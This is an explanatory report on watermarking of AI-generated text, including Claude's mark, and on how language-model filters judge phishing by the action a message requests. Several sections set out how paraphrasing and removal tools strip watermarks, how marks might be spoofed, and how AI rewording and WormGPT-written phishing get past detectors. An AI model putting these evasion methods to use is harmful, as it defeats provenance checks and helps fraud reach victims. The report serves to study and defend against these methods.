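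Google tested whether users noticed the watermark by sending some Gemini queries to a watermarked model and others to an unmarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01%. Google ran that test itself and published only totals, but *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports similar results for prose from two open models, where the watermark changed the text no more than a different random seed did. For computer code, one model's programs passed their tests 3.1 percentage points less often with the watermark, and the other model's showed no measurable loss.

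### How length affects the evidence

An earlier and simpler scheme makes the arithmetic easier to follow. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), a secret rule and the previous word split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list" of equal size, with a new split at every word. The model leans towards green words. A person who doesn't know the lists will use green words about half the time. The detector counts the green words and computes how many standard deviations the count is above chance:

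z = 2 × (green words − T/2) / √T

where T is the number of words, treating each word as one token. Suppose that 60% of the words are green:

| Length in words | Green words | Expected by chance | z | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 12.5 | 1.0 | about 1 in 5 |
| 50 | 30 | 25 | 1.4 | about 1 in 10 |
| 200 | 120 | 100 | 2.8 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| 800 | 480 | 400 | 5.7 | about 1 in 100 million |

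Every row has the same share of green words, but the evidence gets much stronger with length, for the same reason that AI-text detectors work better on longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. A text with 60% green words needs just over 400 words to be flagged.

The more strongly a model favours green words, the less text a detector needs. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, about 80% of the tokens were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of 200-token passages. But favouring green words that strongly changes the model's word probabilities and can make the writing worse. SynthID-Text has a setting that leaves the probabilities unchanged on average, but its watermark is weaker. When Nemecek and colleagues tested this setting with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked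 texts, the detector caught 39% of prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400.

These rates are far below those of the best AI-text detectors, which need no mark and missed fewer than 3% of AI passages in one of the tests described earlier. The tests used different passages, and Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest scoring method, so a company's own watermark detector may do better. Still, there is little reason to assume that a watermark catches more AI text than a good commercial detector. A watermark's main advantage is that its false positive rate doesn't depend on how much human writing resembles AI writing. A person with a limited English vocabulary should be no more likely than anyone else to match a secret key by accident.

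But the false positive rate is low only if the threshold is high enough. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found that SynthID, as set up in a public research toolkit, wrongly flagged 5.4% of texts while detecting only about 20% of those that carried its mark. As of September 2026, no company had published how it calibrates its detector, according to Nemecek and colleagues.

Watermarks also need text in which the model could have chosen different words. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where only "Mathematica" is correct, so the key can't affect the next word. Code has the same problem. Nemecek and colleagues' detector did barely better than guessing on code, and at least a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend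 to be more certain of the next word, which makes their text harder to watermark. Claude's text may therefore be harder to watermark than text from the small open models in these tests.

### What Claude's watermark can and cannot show

A watermark match is evidence that Claude chose some of the words. According to Anthropic, it can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. It also doesn't identify the user. Text from another company's AI wouldn't match, because that company would use a different key.

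The mark's strength depends on how many words Claude chose. If the clerk types the customs notice and asks Claude only to fix the punctuation, almost all the words are still the clerk's, and the few corrections probably won't leave a detectable mark. If the clerk instead writes the notice in Polish and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every English word and the mark is at full strength. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that cleaning up, translating or formatting a release with Claude could stamp it with an AI signature. That is a real concern for translations, but less of one for light corrections.

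A watermark may be fairer to people who use AI only for proofreading, because Pangram often flags their work. Nobody outside Anthropic has published how often Claude's detector flags such work, so this advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

A watermark match also doesn't show where the ideas came from. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* makes this point about students and office workers, who use AI in very different ways. An essay translated by AI can carry the watermark even if every idea in it is the student's.

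A missing mark proves very little. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists many reasons Claude's text might lack a detectable one. An older model may have written the text before Anthropic added marking, the passage may be too short, or someone may have edited it heavily or mixed it into other writing. With some older models, the mark can also be unreliable if a developer changes the default sampling settings.

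Nemecek and colleagues' detection rates show how weak this evidence is. Suppose that 24% of 10,000 texts are AI-written, matching the previous section's estimate for web pages, and that all the AI texts come from one watermarked model. A detector that catches 39% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 936 AI texts and 76 human ones, so about 92% of its flags would be correct. Of the 8,988 texts it didn't flag, 1,464 would still be AI-written, so finding no mark would lower the probability of AI authorship only from 24% to 16%. In practice the probability would fall by even less, because many AI texts come from other companies' models.

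Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text to its source by checking which key matches. Anthropic denies that its mark or key holds any information about users, and the published SynthID-Text method contains none, but outsiders have to take this denial on trust because no outside test could show whether customers have separate keys. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be able to "spoof" a watermark by making other text appear to carry it. Anthropic says a detected mark is not fully conclusive.

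Most people who receive a suspicious message can't check it for a watermark. In November 2026, Stellman noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI companies tightly control their keys and detectors. By early December, Anthropic was offering its text detector as a private preview to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, along with some companies that must check their own output.

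### Rewriting and the removal tools of August 2026

Watermarks survive light editing quite well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can make at most 400 tokens non-green, because each change also affects the list for the next token. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z-score of 6.3, well above the threshold.

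A full paraphrase does much more damage. In SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one word alters its own score and those of the next four tokens. Rewording a whole passage changes nearly all the scores. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, an ordinary paraphrase removed the SynthID mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found one.

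Some watermarks are designed to survive rewording. *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ties the mark to the meaning of each sentence, not to the preceding words or the order of the sentences. In the paper's tests, with a 1% false positive rate, the detector identified up to 90.2% of texts after whole paragraphs were paraphrased, compared with less than 30% for SynthID. But the method generates many candidate sentences and discards most of them, so it samples about 47 times as many tokens as the green-list scheme, which would be very expensive for a service like Claude.

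Within days of Anthropic's announcement, developers began offering tools to remove Claude's watermark. Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, built the first version of the best-known tool in about five hours. It had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 19 August, according to *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stars measure interest in a tool and don't show whether it works.

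There was little reason to think that these tools worked. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported on 13 August that they often only removed metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text mark uses neither, so this does not affect it. Meyer admitted then that his tool's rewriting function did not yet work. Six days later, Stanciuc described a rewriting step, but the tool still came with no guarantee that the mark was gone. The developers could not check their results because Anthropic had not released a detector. As of September, Nemecek and colleagues had still found no published evidence that Meyer's tool worked.

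A tool that rewrites a text thoroughly should remove the mark, as paraphrasing did in the tests. But if the tool uses another company's watermarked model, the result may carry that company's mark. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes, as the humanizers in the previous section did with names and numbers. Meyer told Business Insider that he supports attribution but objects to a method that "treats authorship as a binary thing", because it marks text that Claude only helped to edit. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, rejected the idea that his tool had destroyed Article 50, and noted that people have always made tools to strip metadata and watermarks.

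### Content Credentials

Unlike watermarks, Content Credentials are attached to a file and don't alter its picture, sound or words. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard. Claude attaches a credential to images and other supported files it produces.

The program that makes the file writes a short record of what it did. It then computes a digital fingerprint of the file's contents and signs the fingerprint and the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the contents since the file was signed, the fingerprint no longer matches. C2PA (2025) sets requirements for the file format and for the programs that create or verify credentials. It also keeps a list of trusted services that certify when a file was signed. Anthropic's checker for file credentials is free and open to everyone,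 unlike its text detector.

A valid credential is stronger evidence than a watermark match, because forging one would require the signer's private key, whereas a watermark only gives a probability. But if the courier's photograph of a parcel has a valid credential from a camera, that proves only that the camera made the file. The parcel could still be someone else's, or the doorstep could be in another town.

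Credentials are also easy to lose. Converting the file to another format, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the metadata, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *we can now track ai generated content* (2026) adds that several online tools will strip it. Much of this happens without any intent to deceive, so a missing credential is no sign of deceit. A text watermark is harder to lose this way because it survives copying and pasting.

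### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's June 2026 *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how companies can meet the duty to mark AI output. Around 190 organisations have signed it. Images, audio, video and documents generally need both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text, such as the words in a chat or on a website, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.

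The Code exempts "very short text" from watermarking, currently defined as anything under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. This threshold is expected to fall as methods improve. It is based on the view that current techniques can mark 200 tokens with "at least a basic level of reliability". But Nemecek and colleagues measured a detection rate of only 39% at that length.

The Code also normally requires companies to let the public check for marks in content the public may see. It makes an exception for text because the results may mislead people. Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts, including regulators, police, journalists and researchers, until the technology improves. Anthropic's private preview follows this pattern. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together in some way, so that a person checking a text doesn't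 have to query every company separately.

The Code makes detection without marks optional because it was "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's quality requirements. That judgement seems too harsh for long, unedited prose, on which the best commercial detectors make very few mistakes. It is easier to defend for rewritten text, on which those detectors often fail, but text watermarks fail there too. The Code says marks should withstand ordinary changes, including paraphrasing and repeated translation, "to the extent technically feasible", and the tests of SynthID suggest that this is not yet feasible at a reasonable cost.

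### Scam texts and models that leave no mark

The fraudulent parcel text has about 25 words, or perhaps 35 tokens, far below the Code's threshold. Even if an AI company marked it, a match rate of 60% would give a score of about one standard deviation, which an unmarked text would often reach by chance. The honest customs notice is just as short, so a watermark can't identify the author of either message.

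A phone network could in principle score several messages from one sender together, since 20 texts of 25 words add up to 500 words. But the postal scams in Lu and Butler's collection were nearly identical copies of a few scripts, and copies add no new evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated phrase only once, because a phrase that happened to be green would otherwise raise the score every time it appeared. Combining messages would work better for scams that become long conversations, where the scammer may send hundreds of different sentences. The network would still need access to the right company's detector, and the scammer would have to be using a watermarked model.

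Criminals can avoid such models by running an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. The watermark is added as the model chooses each word, and whoever runs the model controls that step. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is hard to enforce on models that people run on their own computers. The Code encourages developers to build marking into their models and bars signatories from promoting tools that circumvent marks. Its rule against tampering with metadata is looser for open-source systems, whose developers need only include a warning in the documentation, which criminals can ignore.

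## How does a filter read what a message asks for and how it applies pressure?

A scammer can use a model that doesn't watermark its text and disguise the style, but still has to get the reader to do something. A filter that judges a message by what it asks for looks for that action. But many filters also react to particular words, and rewording the message can get it past them.

### From an email to a verdict

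Suppose the parcel fraud arrives as an email with the sender name "Royal Mail" and text about a parcel waiting at a depot. A button marked "Arrange redelivery" opens a page that asks for £1.45 and a card number, and the reader has 24 hours to respond. A filter can judge this email in five steps: extract the requested action, find where it leads, name the pressure tactics, compare the request with what Royal Mail would ask for, and decide.

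Large language models are already very good at identifying what a message asks the reader to do. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 2.9 million distinct phishing emails that members of an industry coalition reported between June 2025 and June 2026. They first removed invisible text, which phishing emails often contain to confuse filters. GPT-5.1 then labelled what each email asked for, and two researchers labelled 1,000 of the emails by hand as a check. The models were scored against their labels using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. GPT-5.1 scored 0.99, while two small open models scored 0.88 and 0.86.

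The parcel email's label would be "follow a link", which was the request in 73% of the emails. Another 13.6% told the reader to phone or use a messaging service, 3% asked for a reply, 1.2% asked the reader to open an attachment, and 0.4% demanded cryptocurrency. About 4% combined several requests, and nearly 5% made no explicit request. Sometimes the request is in an attachment. Of the 143,000 PDFs in the collection, 65% were invoices in a company's name that told the reader to get in touch, usually by phone. The text of emails with PDFs was much shorter, so a filter that skipped the PDF would have little to read.

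The filter then checks where the action leads, since the words on a button can differ from the address behind it. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) expanded shortened links and treated the 10,000 most popular domains as probably safe. They looked up the rest on ScamAdviser, which rates how trustworthy websites are. Phone numbers, reply addresses and payment details need similar checks. In Park and colleagues' collection, 18% of the emails asked only for actions other than following a link, so a link scanner would miss them. These lookups are worthwhile because criminals reuse their details. The 10,352 emails that asked only for cryptocurrency contained 2,539 different wallet addresses.

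This email uses urgency (the 24-hour limit) and authority (the Royal Mail name). To detect these tactics, a developer can give a general-purpose model their definitions or train a classifier on labelled examples.

Comparing the request with the supposed sender's normal behaviour is easy here, because a page outside Royal Mail's website is collecting card numbers in Royal Mail's name. Doing this for every company is harder. Park and colleagues counted 47,301 impersonated companies, and the 100 most common accounted for only 43.8% of the emails that impersonated a company. About a third of all phishing emails in the study impersonated no organisation, so the filter has no known sender to compare them with.

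The filter has to combine these signs to reach a decision. Suppose that 1% of incoming emails are phishing, so the starting odds are 1 to 99, and that the likelihood ratios are 1.5 for a request to follow a link, 1.2 for a deadline, and 200 for a link to a site that doesn't belong to the named company. These ratios are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the signs are independent. The request and the deadline together raise the odds to 1.8 to 99, a probability of under 2%. Adding the link's destination raises them to 360 to 99, or 78%. In this example, the destination gives the filter far more reason to block the email than the wording does.

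Sometimes the filter can't obtain that kind of evidence. Topcuoglu and colleagues labelled 2,742 real messages, many from people asking online whether something was a scam. They marked 802 as "uncertain" because even expert annotators could not classify them without information such as the sender's address.

### PhishFuzzer: the same request in different words

Toth and colleagues built PhishFuzzer, a collection of 23,100 emails in which the wording varies while the request stays the same. They started with 3,300 real emails, 300 from volunteers' inboxes and 3,000 from public collections. Each was phishing, spam (unwanted but not fraudulent) or valid. A language model then wrote six new versions of each email, with instructions to preserve the original intent. It wrote two versions at each of three lengths, from 4–8 sentences up to 25–40, one with a famous organisation and one with an invented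 organisation.

The researchers had to identify each request before they could preserve it. Two experts labelled the request in each of 99 emails as following a link, opening an attachment, replying or "unknown". Five models then labelled each email five times, and an email counted as correct only if all five labels were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 98% of the emails right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 91%, GPT-5.2 88%, DeepSeek 86% and the small model Qwen 2.5-7B 62%.

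Two models then classified all 23,100 emails as phishing, spam or valid, once with only the subject and text, and once with the sender, link addresses and attachment names as well.

| Model and input | Phishing F1 | Phishing emails judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text only | 0.939 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with sender, links and attachments | 0.958 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, text only | 0.893 | 1,190 |
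| Qwen 2.5-72B, with sender, links and attachments | 0.917 | 882 |

From the text alone, Gemini flagged 398 valid emails as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen. The extra data reduced Gemini's false alarms by 46%, to 215. This makes sense because a real bank and a criminal can both ask a customer to sign in, and the sender's domain can show which of them sent the email.

But PhishFuzzer probably exaggerates this benefit, because most of its link data is synthetic. When a model invented an address for a phishing email, it had to use a look-alike or made-up domain, while valid emails and spam could have real official domains. The domains therefore partly revealed which emails were phishing. Real phishing emails sometimes come from legitimate services, like the DocuSign and WeTransfer notifications described earlier, and a domain check would miss these.

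The extra data also made both models worse at recognising spam. The share they recognised fell from 29% with text alone to 25% for Gemini, and from 25% to 19% for Qwen. They mostly misclassified spam as valid email, perhaps because an advertiser's official domain made an unwanted advert look legitimate. These errors matter much less when the goal is to catch fraud than when it is to block unwanted adverts.

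With the extra data, Gemini correctly judged all seven versions of a supposed phishing email to be harmless. This looked like a mistake until the researchers investigated and found that a public collection had mislabelled the original, a genuine enquiry from someone at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

### Asking about intention or about suspicion

A model can correctly identify what a message asks for and still miss the fraud. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, gave four chatbots 20 emails. Four were honest, four were ordinary phishing emails and four were phishing emails written by GPT-4. People wrote another four using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive email credible and relevant, and the last four combined GPT-4 with those rules. The researchers asked each chatbot what each email's intention was and how likely the email was to be suspicious.

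Claude did best. It recognised only one of the four GPT-4 phishing emails as malicious when asked about intention, but all four when asked about suspicion. It recognised three out of four ordinary phishing emails with either question. One of the GPT-4 emails shows why the question about intention is hard. It told students that a station would close for two weeks and directed them to a web page for the new shuttle timetable. "To inform students about a closure" is a reasonable description of the email's apparent intention, but it would not help a fraud filter.

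In 2026, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported a similar comparison, with five newer models and 20 emails, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. The models again did much better when asked about suspicion, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified every email correctly. However, Mistral flagged many of the honest emails when asked that question. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models flagging more emails of every kind, which would not make a filter more accurate. The test included only five honest emails, which is too few to settle this.

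The researchers also ran a larger test, with 363 phishing emails and 18 honest ones, that asked about suspicion but not intention. Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the honest ones, though with only 18 honest emails, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 17%. GPT-4o caught 15% of the AI-written phishing emails that the researchers had sent to volunteers, and flagged two of the 18 honest emails. A lower threshold would hardly have helped GPT-4o, because its average suspicion score on a scale of 0 to 100 was 22 for the honest emails and 24 for phishing emails written by Claude.

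When Claude explained its suspicions, it often mentioned the sender's address. Such explanations aren't always reliable, but this one fits the results from PhishFuzzer. A filter that reads only the stated request would miss emails like the one about the shuttle timetable, because honest organisations often ask people to look at timetables. A filter also has to judge whether the sender has a plausible reason to make the request and whether the action leads where the reader expects.

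### How much the tactics reveal

A message's persuasion tactics might help a filter judge it when the request looks ordinary. The 2026 version of *SoK*, the review of AI-written phishing, tested this with a model that scored emails for six of Cialdini's principles: authority, liking, reciprocity, social proof, scarcity and commitment. The model scored the principles in 21 pairs because messages often combine them.

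Among emails written by people, phishing scored higher than honest email on every reported pair. The largest effect was a modest 0.304, which means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen phishing email scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one about 65% of the time. The difference almost disappeared among AI-written emails. Phishing scored higher on only two pairs, with effects of 0.039 and 0.032, which means the phishing email scored higher in about 52% of such comparisons. Honest email scored slightly higher on twelve pairs, and seven showed no significant difference.

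This happened because AI made honest emails more persuasive too. The score for liking, a friendly tone that builds rapport, rose by 0.70 in phishing and by 0.81 in honest email. If a clerk's chatbot makes the customs notice warm and authoritative, a filter that counts persuasive phrases is less able to distinguish it from the fraud. The human and AI emails came from different collections, so some of the change may reflect their subjects rather than who wrote them.

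*SoK* also describes a detector by Nahmias and colleagues that uses language models to reason about the social engineering in an email. They trained it only on traditional phishing and honest emails, yet the cues it learned still helped with unfamiliar phishing. Asking whether a deadline or a claim of authority makes sense may work better than measuring how persuasive the prose is, but the two studies did not compare them directly.

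### Whether rewording defeats these filters

Rewording defeats many AI-text detectors because it changes the style they measure. It shouldn't affect a filter that really reads the request, but older phishing filters mostly read words. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, describe a common way to turn an email into numbers for such a filter, called TF-IDF. It gives each word a weight:

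weight = log(1 + times the word appears in the email) × log(all emails ÷ emails containing the word)

If "redelivery" appears once in an email and in only 10 of 10,000 emails overall, its weight is 0.69 × 6.9, or about 4.8. A word in every email has a weight of zero. The filter learns which heavily weighted words are typical of phishing. If an AI replaces "redelivery" with "a second delivery attempt", the word's weight in that email drops to zero, even though the request is the same.

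Kulal and colleagues' filter corrects misspellings and separates words that criminals have run together, such as "travelagency". This defends against crude disguises, but not against replacing one correctly spelled word with another. The filter also deletes numbers and replaces each link with a generic word, so it can't use the link's destination to judge the email. It was 94.26% accurate on emails from later years than its training data, but 83% of those emails were legitimate, so a filter that flagged nothing would have been 83% accurate. All the legitimate emails came from the company Enron in 2001 and 2002, while the phishing emails were from 2015 or later, so the filter may partly have learned to recognise old office email.

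*E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 papers on phishing detection and found that most relied on the same few email collections, largely from before 2010. One email in a popular collection offers a free holiday and a "Pentium PC". Filters that train and test on the same collection often score above 98%. Pajola and colleagues used language models to create a harder test, E-PhishLLM, which has 16,616 emails in three languages, half of them phishing. The filters did much worse on it, and according to Toth and colleagues, the accuracy of older machine-learning methods fell by up to 40 percentage points. A drop that large would leave a near-perfect filter not much better than guessing.

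Those emails also differ from the old ones in language and subject, so rewording alone can't explain the whole fall. *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared original phishing emails with AI rewordings more directly. According to Toth and colleagues' summary, accuracy dropped substantially for Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint and older machine-learning methods.

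*SoK* reports the broadest test, covering five detectors from academic research and five from industry. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on AI-written phishing than on human-written phishing. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still poor. Here too, the AI-written and human-written collections differed in more than authorship.

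A controlled part of the study avoided that problem by rewording the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. One method mainly swapped in synonyms, one followed fixed rules, and one let a language model rewrite freely. The detectors' verdicts differed significantly between the three methods, so wording alone can change whether a phishing message gets past a detector.

Detection also depends on which AI wrote the message. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing messages that DeepSeek wrote from the same prompts. A detector from Opara and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, caught 87.8% of them. It measures style, using features such as the number of imperative verbs, and its developers had reported 96% accuracy on their own data. But a high detection rate alone doesn't show how many honest messages a detector would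 also stop, and a good result against one AI is weak evidence of how it would perform against another.

Stronger language models handle rewording better. On PhishFuzzer's reworded emails, Gemini 3.1 Pro was as accurate as on the originals or up to two percentage points better, while Qwen 2.5 was less accurate. Toth and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen many of the public originals during training, which would have inflated its accuracy on them. Gemini's result is the best evidence so far that a filter can recognize the same request in different wordings, though it comes from one model and mostly synthetic emails.

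### Why the request is harder to change than the words

Criminals can reword a message for almost nothing, but they make no money if nobody does what it asks. Heiding and colleagues express a criminal's expected revenue from one email as a product:

revenue = money gained per victim × chance of a click × chance that a click leads to payment

The estimates are $136 in revenue per victim, a 53.8% chance of a click on a fully automated AI email and a 2.35% chance that a click pays off, which gives about $1.72 per email. Researching the target, writing the email and sending it cost about five cents. The criminal could therefore afford to have an AI write many versions of each email, but removing the request would reduce the revenue to zero. The $1.72 is probably too high, because the volunteers had signed up to receive marketing emails and the 2.35% comes from legitimate businesses, but the argument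 holds even with a much lower figure.

Park and colleagues' data partly supports this reasoning. No theme accounted for more than 21.3% of the emails, but 73% asked the reader to follow a link. However, criminals can also change what they ask for. The share of phishing emails about invoices that asked the reader to phone or send a message rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. The 2015 figure is less certain because it comes from a small historical collection, but the increase is large. One reason for the change may be that link scanners can't check phone numbers. Emails about account problems, by contrast, made much the same requests as before, even though their vocabulary moved from mailboxes to cloud storage.

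A new kind of request does take work for the scammer, since someone has to answer the phone. That work may be decreasing, because *SoK* lists research systems in which an AI conducts the fraudulent call itself.

Rewording can also make a request less explicit. Among the messages in *SoK* that a language model had rewritten freely, those that got past two leading detectors mentioned logins or accounts 36 to 38 percentage points less often than those the detectors caught, and asked the reader to submit information 32 to 39 points less often. Direct instructions to visit a web page were about equally common in both groups. A criminal can therefore drop "verify your account" from the email and request the password on the website instead. Some save the request for a later message.

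The argument is right about the criminal's goal but overstates how fixed the requested action is. A fraud needs some route to the victim's money or accounts, such as a link, a phone number, a file or a conversation. A filter that detects only "click here and enter your password" covers one of these routes, and criminals have already shown they can use others.

### Scam detection on phones and in browsers

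Email providers can check a sender's domain and compare millions of messages. A tool on a phone or in a browser may have only the text on the screen, but it can check text messages and chats that don't pass through an email filter. According to Topcuoglu and colleagues, security companies are adding language models to both browser extensions and email systems. The developer must either send private messages to a server or run a model on the device. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary phone, while one with 8 billion takes up about 4 gigabytes.

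Topcuoglu and colleagues' benchmark shows what the smaller size can cost. They asked nine general models to label the 2,742 messages as scam, clean or uncertain. These are some of the results:

| Model and prompt | All labels correct | Scams recognised | Clean messages recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple prompt | 49.7% | 95.8% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a list of common scam signs | 57.4% | 91.8% | 41.9% |
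| Llama 3.1 70B, simple prompt | 61.0% | 91.9% | 42.6% |
| ChatGPT 4o1, simple prompt | 64.1% | 92.4% | 58.3% |

With the simple prompt, the small Llama model flagged almost every scam, but only because it labelled nearly everything a scam. Adding a list of signs such as urgency, unusual forms of payment and requests for personal information made it far more useful without using more memory. The larger Llama model, with ten worked examples in its prompt, achieved the best overall result, 65.3%.

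These scores are much worse than those in Lu and Butler's test, where a similar Llama model wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless texts, but the two tests used very different messages. Many in the newer benchmark came from people who had asked Reddit whether they were being scammed, which left out the easy cases. Models also lost marks for failing to answer "uncertain". The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better.

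Adding safety ratings for links improved the larger Llama model only from 61.0% to 61.9%. GPT-4 Turbo got much worse, and its share of scams recognised fell from 83% to 10.5%. The prompt included an instruction to answer "scam" if a link was unsafe, and GPT-4 Turbo may have treated the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. These results qualify those from PhishFuzzer, where invented domains made the link data unusually informative. A filter should treat a known bad link as strong evidence of a scam, but a link with no bad reputation may just be new.

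A specialised classifier can be much smaller than any of these models. BERT, whose basic version has 110 million parameters, labelled 59% of messages correctly after the researchers trained it on part of their collection. But when a security company tried it on 59,991 of its own messages, BERT got 39% right, while the larger Llama model got 60%. A classifier like this would fit easily on a phone, but it would need regular retraining as scams change.

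When it is unclear whether a message is genuine, a phone or browser can also suggest a way to check it, which is more useful than blocking it. In Heiding and colleagues' 2023 study, the chatbots suggested checking a discount offer on the company's official website. For the parcel email, the device could suggest entering the tracking number on Royal Mail's own site, without using the link.

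## How much does AI authorship say about whether a message is harmful?

Blocking every AI-written message would be much simpler than checking what each message asks for, but it would make sense only if AI authorship were a good enough sign of harm. That depends on how often criminals use AI compared with honest people, and researchers have measured criminals' use much better than honest people's.

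### How much malicious email AI writes

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of spam and attack emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They had no record of which emails AI had written, so they calibrated three detection methods on emails from before ChatGPT's release and on AI-written emails they had generated. They then ran all three methods on the whole collection.

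All three methods showed AI use rising steadily after ChatGPT's release. By April 2025, according to the most precise method, AI was writing at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks someone senior in a company to transfer money. These estimates are deliberately low and more than a year old. They also cover only emails that Barracuda caught, so the real shares are higher if AI-written attacks get past its filters more often than human-written ones.

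In this collection, AI authorship was more common in spam than in the more dangerous emails that seek fraudulent transfers. Spam is mostly a nuisance, but a single fraudulent transfer can cost a company a great deal of money.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but conveyed about as much urgency. Attackers also seemed to be using AI to write several versions of the same message and test which worked best. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, Hao told Wang (2025) that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

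By contrast, the laboratory studies that *SoK* reviewed often found a wider mix of persuasion techniques in AI-written phishing, perhaps because researchers ask for them. For *David versus Goliath*, Greco, Desolda and colleagues had WormGPT, a chatbot that complies with malicious requests, write 1,000 phishing emails, and most of their prompts told it to use one of Cialdini's principles of persuasion. A criminal who pastes in an old scam and asks for better English will mostly get the same scam back. Still, urgency is only one tactic, and others may have changed more.

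Greco and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell WormGPT's phishing emails from 1,000 written by people, and several were 99% accurate. But every email in the collection was phishing, so that accuracy isn't evidence of whether an AI-written email is likely to be harmful. The researchers intended the classifiers to give people a better explanation when another system had already flagged an email, rather than to filter emails.

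### Blocking AI-written mail among one million emails

Suppose a mail provider with a perfect AI-text detector handles one million emails, of which 1% are harmful. AI wrote half of the harmful emails and 30% of the honest ones. These percentages are invented, although the AI-written share of harmful emails is close to Hao and colleagues' figure for spam.

In a hypothetical set of one million emails, 10,000 are harmful and 990,000 are honest. AI wrote 5,000 of the harmful emails and 297,000 of the honest ones. A rule against AI-written text would therefore stop about 59 honest emails for every harmful one, and the 5,000 harmful emails written by people would still arrive.

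Only 1.7% of the blocked emails are harmful, compared with 1% of all emails. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.7, so the detector has told the provider very little about harm. The result changes a great deal with the share of honest email that AI writes:

| Honest emails written by AI | Harmful emails stopped | Honest emails stopped | Likelihood ratio | Share of blocked emails that are harmful |
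|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 9,900 | 50 | 33.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 99,000 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 30% | 5,000 | 297,000 | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 495,000 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 70% | 5,000 | 693,000 | 0.7 | 0.7% |

If hardly any honest senders use AI, AI authorship is a strong sign that an email is harmful, though blocking all AI-written emails would still stop more honest emails than harmful ones. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) suggested that knowing whether a machine wrote an email could be a valuable indicator for a spam filter. That could have been true when few honest people used AI for email, but the indicator loses value as more of them do. It is worthless when 50% of honest senders use AI, and at 70% an AI-written email is less than half as likely to be harmful as a human-written one.

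Criminals may also use AI more, which would raise the ratio again. Even if AI wrote every harmful email and 30% of the genuine ones, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 ÷ 30, or 3.3, and only about 3.3% of AI-written emails would be harmful. For business email compromise, the ratio may already be below 1. If criminals write 14% of those emails with AI, AI authorship is evidence that an email is genuine in any company where more than 14% of genuine emails are AI-written.

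### How often honest senders use AI

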